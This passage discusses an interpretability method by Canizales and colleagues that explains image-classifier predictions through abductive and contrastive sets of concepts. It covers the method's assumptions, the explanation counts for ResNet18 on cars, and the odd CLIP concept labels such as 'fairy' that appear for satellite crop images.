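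Checking a set of concepts would normally require testing every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so they need only one run of the prediction head. They report evidence for this assumption, but a concept that counts strongly against the class could violate it. The method also assumes that erasing one concept leaves the others unchanged, which isn't always true.

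A single image can have many explanations. For cars that a ResNet18 classified correctly, one search found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive sets of concepts per image. However, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover all the images in most of the groups studied, and sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets did.

The concept directions come from CLIP's representations of words. When CLIP itself classified satellite images, the most widely applicable explanations for "annual crop" included "fairy" and "coal". Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts like these as signs of spurious reasoning, but "fairy" is probably the wrong name for the concept. CLIP's direction for "fairy" may overlap with the direction for a colour or texture found in the fields. Looking at the satellite images that lie furthest along the "fairy" direction could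 suggest a better name.
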